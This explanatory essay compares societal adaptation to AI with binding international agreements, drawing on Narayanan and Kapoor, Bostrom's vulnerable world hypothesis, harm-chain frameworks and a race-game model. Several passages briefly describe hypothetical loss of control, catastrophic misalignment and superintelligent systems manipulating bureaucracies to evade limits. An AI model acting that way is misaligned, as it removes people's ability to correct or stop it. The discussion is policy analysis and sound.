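# Social adaptation and binding international coordination as responses to transformative technology

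## What adaptation and binding coordination are

Adaptation and binding coordination are two ways of responding to a powerful new technology. Adaptation means changing society so that the technology does less harm, while taking as given what the technology can do and how widely it has spread. Binding coordination means that states make a legally binding agreement to limit the technology itself, normally with some way of checking on each other and some consequence for a state that violates the agreement. Both are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and some people now advocate each as a response to it.

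Society's response to the car is an everyday example of adaptation. Speed limits, seat belts and driver education make crashes rarer or less deadly, and none of them limits who may build a car. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. A seat belt alters the car without limiting what it can do, so it is a different kind of measure from a device that holds every car below 30 miles an hour. An example of binding coordination is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

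### From a new capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of adaptation to AI. It describes the route from a new AI capability to the damage it causes as five steps, and sorts countermeasures by where they act. Each kind acts just before the step it is meant to prevent or reduce.

| Step | What happens | Measures that act just before it |
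|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a system with some capability | Development interventions (capability-modifying) |
| Diffusion | The capability reaches various users | Diffusion interventions (capability-modifying) |
| Use | Someone uses the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or not | Avoidance (adaptation) |
| Initial harm | The use leads to a first harmful event | Defence (adaptation) |
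| Impact | That event leads to further damage, such as lost lives or money | Remedy (adaptation) |

A capability-modifying intervention changes which AI capabilities exist or who gets access to them. Adaptation covers the rest of the chain.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one person to get into a computer system. Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model that writes convincing messages. During development, the company could train the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, or make its output easier to recognise as machine-written. During diffusion, it could release the model in stages, or keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who break the terms of service. It could also publish the model's parameters, which would make it an open-weight model. Anyone with the hardware could then run and alter it,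 and the company could not take it back.

Suppose a criminal uses the model to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes this use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, and the state can threaten punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat deters people beforehand. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gains access to sensitive files. Defence makes that less likely. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot phishing, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.

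The impact follows when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result. Some measures can still limit the harm at this stage. The firm may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can give engineers fewer reasons to work for the buyer, since documents are often of limited use without the engineers' unwritten knowledge. For an ordinary financial scam, the more familiar remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

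The boundaries between the categories are blurry because an analyst has to choose which event to call the initial harm, and some measures affect several steps at once. For example, staged release is a diffusion measure, but Bernardi and colleagues also recommend it to help society adapt by giving it more time.

Where a measure acts on the chain is also separate from who has committed to it and how firmly. A limit on development can be a company policy, a national law or a treaty. States can also sign treaties that help adaptation. For example, Bernardi and colleagues list international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists as a form of avoidance. So a measure can be both adaptation and binding coordination, or neither. The dispute is mostly about whether states should bind one another to limits at the first two steps, or leave those steps largely alone and work on the last three.

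### Adaptation and resilience

Adaptation is a set of changes, while resilience is the capacity that lets a society make such changes and get through the harm that happens anyway. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience narrowly, as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, and then carrying out the responses and measuring whether they worked.

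The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience more broadly, as a society's capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm. It describes four functions of resilience and gives examples for cyberattacks. Multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist an attack. Splitting a network into sealed segments helps it absorb one, because it can cut off infected machines while backup systems carry the critical work. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and incident reporting helps it adapt before the next attack.

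The parts of that capacity can conflict. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) distinguish coping capacity, which a society can draw on immediately after a shock, from adaptive capacity, which covers longer-term change. They observe that coping tends to preserve the existing system, whereas adaptation may require replacing parts of it. A country with excellent emergency services could still be slow to change its laws.

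Adaptation can also be reactive or proactive. Reactive adaptation responds to harm as it appears. Road safety was largely reactive, because the toll rose for decades before public pressure for safer cars peaked in the mid-1960s. Proactive adaptation anticipates harm. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. An advantage of reacting is that people know what they are dealing with, but somebody has to be hurt first, and it works only if society can still respond after the damage.

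### What makes an agreement binding

"Binding" has a minimal legal sense and a fuller practical one. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), the usual starting point in international relations, describes international commitments along three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation means that a state is legally bound, so others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rules state unambiguously what they require, permit or forbid. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party to interpret and apply the rules or to settle disputes.

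A legal obligation is enough to make an agreement binding in the minimal sense. The practical usefulness of a binding agreement to limit a dangerous technology also depends on its precision, verification (how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement) and the consequences for breach. Delegation overlaps with verification and consequences, since an outside body may check compliance or rule on a violation, but states can also inspect one another and retaliate themselves.

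| Instrument | Legal obligation | Precision | Checking and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment, such as a company's safety framework | None | Varies | The company or state can drop it without legal consequence |
| Confidence-building measure, such as a hotline | None | Varies | None in law; its use is to make a rival's conduct easier to read |
| Framework treaty, such as the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Yes | Low | No independent authority |
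| Precise treaty with no strong outside body, such as the 1963 test ban | Yes | High | Left almost wholly to the parties |
| Treaty with a dispute procedure, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | Yes | High | A third party rules on complaints |
| Domestic statute, such as a cap on a pollutant | Yes, within one state | High | Agencies enforce it and courts interpret it |

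Most AI risk management is in the top row. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and they describe such efforts as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Domestic law is at the hard end of the scale, and in a well-run legal system it is usually firmer than any treaty. But a national AI law, however strict, is not binding coordination, because it leaves rival developers in other countries unrestrained.

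A treaty can be legally binding but unenforced. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise, but Abbott and colleagues note that it delegates almost no legal authority. If a party broke it, the others would have to detect the breach and respond themselves. The Vienna Convention is weaker in another way. It was legally binding, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it imposed no binding restrictions on ozone-depleting emissions. An agreement can also be precise without being binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East-West undertakings on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

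A treaty can be binding even if states don't comply with it or it demands very little of them. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, because otherwise nobody could ask whether legal form improves compliance. Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often choose softer arrangements on purpose. The most binding arrangement is therefore not automatically the best.

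### The parallel with climate policy

Climate policy makes a similar distinction between mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions to reduce climate change. Adaptation reduces the damage from the change that still happens, for instance through flood defences or different crops. Bernardi and colleagues compare mitigation with capability-modifying interventions, and climate adaptation with adaptation to AI. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, a substantial share for the secondary response.

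The climate comparison is more useful for explaining the categories than for judging how well each will work. Emissions do harm gradually, and scientists can measure both the gases and the warming, so a city can raise its sea wall as the water rises. AI harm may be sudden, and the first clear evidence of a danger may be a disaster. It is also harder to trace. Bernardi and colleagues describe causation as far more indirect and unpredictable for AI than for climate change or smoking, and they worry that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly.

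*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly contrasts AI development, which is fast and exponential, with ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear. It concludes that an AI agreement should restrict development from its first stage, whereas the ozone treaties began with a framework and added limits later. A limit on dangerous AI capability is also probably harder to write down than a limit on carbon dioxide. A treaty can count tonnes of carbon dioxide because each tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but dangerous capability has no comparable unit.

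### Three kinds of AI risk

But not all AI harm is sudden, and how well either response works depends a good deal on the kind of harm. The three kinds that matter most are misuse, loss of control, and gradual loss of human influence.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as in fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. It fits the five-step chain best because it involves a user, an event and a victim.

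In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The chain doesn't fit this case exactly, because there may be no "user". Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest "operation" as a more general word for the third step.

People could gradually lose influence through steps that are legal and even profitable, without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI replaces that work, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on human decisions may lose out to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could be permanent, and as bad for humanity as a sudden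 takeover.

It is hard to say where the "initial harm" occurs in such a process. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a similar example, which they call loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because AI seems to make them more efficiently. Their suggested adaptations include limits on automating high-stakes decisions, mandatory human oversight, and agencies with the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies break up harmful corporate arrangements. Such agencies would work only while they still answer to people.

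### The position in late 2026

The question is pressing in late 2026 because the dangers have become concrete while diplomacy is still weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes dealing with the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as work for the coming months and as preparation for the next generation of threats. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed on a confidence-building measure, a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed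 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither step limits what anyone may develop. At a Pacific summit that same week, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

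## The case for relying on adaptation

The weakness of AI diplomacy matters less if societies can manage AI mostly by adapting to it. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the fullest argument that they can. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. In 2026 they wrote another essay for the institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action.

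They argue mainly against nonproliferation, which covers any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. They say little about treaties, but a treaty to limit AI would be nonproliferation on the largest scale, and they object to nonproliferation partly because it would need unprecedented international coordination. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission when the question is what rival states should do.

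### An older argument about risk

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case about technology in general in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He defined anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as dealing with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. Banning the sale of a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because life is uncertain. Anticipation is better only if people know which danger is coming, when it will come, how to stop it and how much effort that takes, and then act on what they know.

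In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test, because first models are rarely reliable and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what went wrong. He also thought that guarding against every conceivable danger would cost so much that small organisations could no longer compete, leaving all the risk concentrated in a few large ones. Fewer things would then go wrong, but an unexpected failure would more likely be catastrophic, because society would have concentrated its response in one place and used up its spare resources on prevention.

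In the same letter, Wildavsky wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload society's capacity to respond, and he also wanted protection against the most likely or most dangerous evils. According to the publisher's summary of his *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His work therefore gives little support for refusing to prevent a catastrophe that people can describe in advance.

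### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a worldview and not as a proof, but the case for adaptation that runs through the two essays comes to roughly this:

1. AI changes the economy at the speed at which people and organisations adopt it, which is much slower than the speed at which laboratories improve it.
2. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium that would let governments keep it from spreading.
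3. A regime that depends on one chokepoint fails all at once, whereas defences spread across society fail piecemeal.
4. Restrictions burden people who have done no harm, and they tend to escalate.
5. Therefore governments should put resilience first.

The conclusion leaves room for some restrictions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

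### Slow adoption and fast attackers

The first premise is that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them are separate processes, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. To adopt a tool, a hospital has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators, and it has reason to be careful. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis. For use outside such high-stakes settings, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

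Those figures are now two years old, and critics disputed the picture they gave even when they were new. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer such claims by asking what people use the tools for. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys measured different things, so neither refutes the other. The AI Futures Project's better point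 is that it worries most about adoption by the AI laboratories themselves, and little stops a laboratory from using its own newest model.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that slow adoption does not hold back criminals, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. Their argument about misuse therefore rests on how well society prepares and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption may even help attackers, since a hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to adopt a better defence.

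### Why they expect defenders to cope

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the history of tools that find software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send the program down each of its possible paths. For years such tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, including criminals. The tools nevertheless became central to defence. Defenders paid for much of their development, and defenders have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society has already adapted to one jump to superhuman flaw-finding without restricting access to it, and they question whether language models need a different response.

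The inference is stronger for large software companies than for anyone else, because finding a flaw protects only those who can also repair it and install the repair. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet completely upset the balance for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They propose funding AI-assisted testing for these bodies and extending bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, beyond the products of technology companies.

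Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences downstream of the model, because a model often cannot tell how its output will be used. In their example of phishing, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so a model strict enough to stop the fraudster would be useless to the marketing department. Restricting models also takes tools away from defenders, while a determined adversary can train its own model.

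Narayanan and Kapoor need another argument for biological weapons, since nobody can send out a repair for the human body as a company does for its software. They point out that an attacker who has the information still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can act at those stages by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not AI supplied the instructions. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI is lowering the skill needed to design and make pathogens, and that states will have the capability even if companies keep it from everyone else. Both points could be true. Defence at the later stages then depends on how good the screening is, and Narayanan and Kapoor list better screening among the things governments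 still have to do.

### No uranium, and a single chokepoint

Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Narayanan and Kapoor think it was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rivals can match the most advanced models within months. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for an equivalent of uranium, but the two think export controls on chips do little to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

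This leads to their central objection, that nonproliferation is brittle. Suppose a government relies on keeping a dangerous capability inside three companies. If a thief copies one model's parameters, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train an equivalent, the protection disappears for everyone at once. The damage is worse if people have prepared no other defences. Defences against phishing, by comparison, are spread out. Each stops some attacks that the others miss, and one can fail without disabling the rest.

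Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their 2025 essay that restriction creates new weaknesses. If a few companies supply the models on which thousands of applications run, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that centralising could produce the powerful systems it is meant to prevent. For example, a developer that wants its chatbot to judge whether a user is malicious may give it access to the user's search history and let it make more decisions by itself.

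The brittleness of limits is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but a weaker reason to have none. If two societies have the same defences and one also restricts the most dangerous models, a failure of the restriction leaves that society in the same position as the other. The objection therefore depends on a further claim, that restrictions leave the defences weaker than they would otherwise have been. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim, arguing that restrictions draw attention away from downstream defences and deny good tools to defenders. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and exempting defenders from a restriction would reduce it. Spread-out defences can also fail all at once, for example if thousands of hospitals run the same software.

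### "Extraordinary" interventions

Their fourth premise is about liberty. The 2026 essay gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative could deal with the risk.
- It restricts the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose general-purpose tool a criminal might misuse.
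- It bypasses the normal processes of government and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The three marks are matters of degree, and a measure can count as extraordinary without having all of them. The more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. A licensing regime that let the government decide which models could be released would rank much higher.

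Some of the boldest current proposals are precautionary and would restrict companies that had harmed nobody, but they would not bypass democracy. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Passing a law through Congress is normal government, and so is a treaty that a legislature has debated and ratified. The objection about bypassing democracy therefore counts more against rule by decree than against binding coordination itself.

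The three marks rest on a principle from the 2025 essay that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor think beliefs about AI catastrophe are of this kind. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no precise model or record of similar past events that could show who is right.

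Advocates of adaptation also expect restrictions to escalate. A limit on a few companies leaves other routes to the technology open, so a government that wants it to work has to extend it to open-weight models, then to customers' access to models that companies run on their own servers, and perhaps eventually to what researchers may publish and where they may travel. Limits on AI might need rebuilding every few years, which the nuclear regime did not. Advocates of adaptation reasonably ask those who favor restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

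People who favor relying on adaptation cite encryption as their main precedent. The American government put export controls on encryption software, proposed mandatory back doors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the code of one encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

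The case shows that a government can badly misjudge a tool with both good and bad uses. It is less convincing as evidence of escalation, because the government backed down. The growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists took up dynamite, which they also mention, is better evidence of that. Encryption is also a favourable example for their side, because it mainly protects its users and because an algorithm short enough to print on a T-shirt is far harder to contain than a model that needs costly hardware to run.

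### Why governments neglect resilience

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful no matter what AI turns out to be. These "no regret" policies, as they call them, include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical expertise in government, and support for the free press. More cautiously, they also recommend open model releases, competition between developers and a variety of regulators, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Encouraging open release is a decision about who gets a capability, so their programme goes somewhat beyond adaptation.

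Governments have done little of this. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is because resilience needs many decision-makers to work together. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and firms need timely information. In the United States, vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades make this very difficult. By contrast, restricting AI companies may require only the president, who could invoke the Defense Production Act, and it is morally satisfying because it burdens the companies that create the risk. Even on measures both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and protection for safety research, Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action.

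This explanation damages their own case, because a strategy made of ordinary policy may fail if the government cannot carry out ordinary policy. They reply that repairing normal government is hard but worthwhile, since it would help with every later technology and with democracy in general. That is a good reason to attempt the repair, but not to expect it in time, and timing matters by their own account. If restriction delays the spread of a capability by at most a few months, a government that needs years to fund hospital cybersecurity will act too late. Their comparison is also uneven in places, because they judge nonproliferation by how it would probably work and resilience by how it could work if governments improved.

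This objection only partly weakens the case for adaptation. Partial adaptation is still useful. A hospital that repairs its systems is safer even if Congress never acts, and companies and insurers can do part of the work without waiting for a law. Binding coordination also needs capable governments, since each country has to negotiate the agreement, get it through a legislature, staff the inspections and respond to cheating. Government weakness therefore favours a quick executive order over both adaptation and a treaty. On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case for spending much more on resilience, but a weaker one for trusting that resilience will be ready.

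### The reply that AI is not a normal technology

Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies altogether. The blogger oliviahelens reads the 2025 essay as moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" to "AI is normal", and argues that neither step follows. Slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and is little evidence about the technology itself or about the world 50 years later. A slow transformation could still differ in kind from electricity, because AI can do some of the thinking that earlier tools only assisted. The blogger grants, however, that the conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could hold even if the rest of the essay fails.

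The AI Futures Project adds that gradual change can also be fast. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, along a curve with no sudden jumps, but compares that curve to the slope of Mount Everest, which has no jumps either and which nobody would want to ski down. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project objects that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as though it were safe. It compares their position to early March 2020, when some people thought a global COVID pandemic too uncertain to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

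Narayanan and Kapoor had answered the complaint about the word "normal" before oliviahelens made it. In their guide, they write that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They claim that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society, which gives people many points at which to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. They add that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

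This deals with the complaint about the label but leaves the policy conclusion with less support. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the restated thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology to those who share it, and a claim that weak cannot justify rejecting nonproliferation. That rejection depends on the stronger claim that the outside limits will hold, which the AI Futures Project denies. It expects laboratories with superintelligent systems to use them to get past such bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

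Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. According to oliviahelens, the Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already beat the median member of the public, and it extrapolates that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The prediction would be refuted if models then surpassed those forecasters rather than just matching them.

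In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their opponents are no longer the only people worried about that possibility. Common Dreams reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, and they plan to develop their benchmarking project into an early warning system. But a warning helps only if a government can act on it quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence that the American government can.

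## The case for binding international coordination

Some dangers may leave no time between the warning and the damage, and some may be too large for any one government to stop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that such dangers would require far stronger global governance than exists now. The paper is about technology in general and mentions a race to build superintelligence only in a note, but its argument fits that race closely.

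### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because societies have not been especially careful.

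The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

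- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve collective action problems, in which each party gains by acting alone though all would be better off if all held back, when vital security interests are at stake.
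- People's motives vary widely. Many care a good deal about money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have shut the physics departments, but the expelled students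 would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes to find what people had hidden, but only after nuclear explosions in a few cities.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on restrictions on AI partly because it has no bottleneck like uranium. In the "easy nukes" story, the lack of a bottleneck is the danger. Both could be right, in which case restriction would be possible only before the method becomes common knowledge.

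### Which dangers need global governance

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what goes wrong, because each calls for a different remedy.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Extremely effective policing within every state, and global governance if some states refuse to provide it |
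| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | "Safe first strike", in which the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, usually with ordinary regulation inside each state |
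| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would wrongly accept | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, as long as less careful actors do not follow |

Policing within states does little to prevent a safe first strike, because the state itself would be the attacker. Bostrom suspects that such policing could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Policing is essential against a pathogen that one person could make and release, but a single country that declined to monitor its laboratories would endanger everyone else.

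Bostrom counts a race to superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take a greater risk. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. If they had instead found a 1% chance and needed another ten years to settle the matter, they would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Actors who do not want a catastrophe and judge the odds correctly can still take such a risk because they cannot be sure that their rivals will hold back.

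Other AI dangers fall under different types in the table. Someone who used an open-weight model to make a pathogen would be exploiting a Type-1 vulnerability. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe looks more like Type-2b, because thousands of firms and agencies each take a small, profitable step. An agreement between the leading AI powers would therefore address the race directly but would, at best, only partly address these other dangers.

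### Why not wait?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to coordinate if they waited until they could see a specific danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers recognized the threat of nuclear annihilation and could have greatly reduced it by scrapping most of their weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States have to explain why an agreement is needed, bargain over terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is persuaded, another may have changed its mind. The damage could come very soon after a clear warning.

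This is a good reason to build some capacity for agreement early, but it does not show how much. The hypothesis covers every technology anyone might ever invent, so it gives little guidance about any particular one. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes it seriously but observes that nobody can test it in the usual sense. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly version without arguing for it.

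Nielsen also points out that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. The same technology could therefore be a black ball in one society and a grey ball in another, so adaptation matters more than the urn metaphor suggests.

### The race as a game

A simple model shows why a promise may not be enough. Two developers each choose whether to hold back on dangerous AI or race to build it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

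| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each side does better by promising to hold back and then racing.

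Binding terms change the sums by making a broken promise costly. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *F* the penalty for it and *p* the probability of detection. A party does better by keeping the agreement when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the table, the gain from cheating on a partner who holds back is 6 − 3 = 3. If the penalty is 10, detection has to be more than 30% likely to deter cheating. If the penalty is 5, detection has to be more than 60% likely, and if it is below 3, even certain detection will not deter anyone. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the penalty needed falls as verification improves, and a large enough penalty can make up for imperfect verification.

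Often the only penalty for cheating is that the other side goes back to racing. If A cheats and is caught, it then gets 1 instead of 6. With a probability *p* of being caught, A's expected result from cheating is 6(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 6 − 5*p*. This is less than the 3 it would get by complying only if *p* exceeds 60%. An agreement whose only penalty is its own collapse therefore needs much better verification than one with sanctions.

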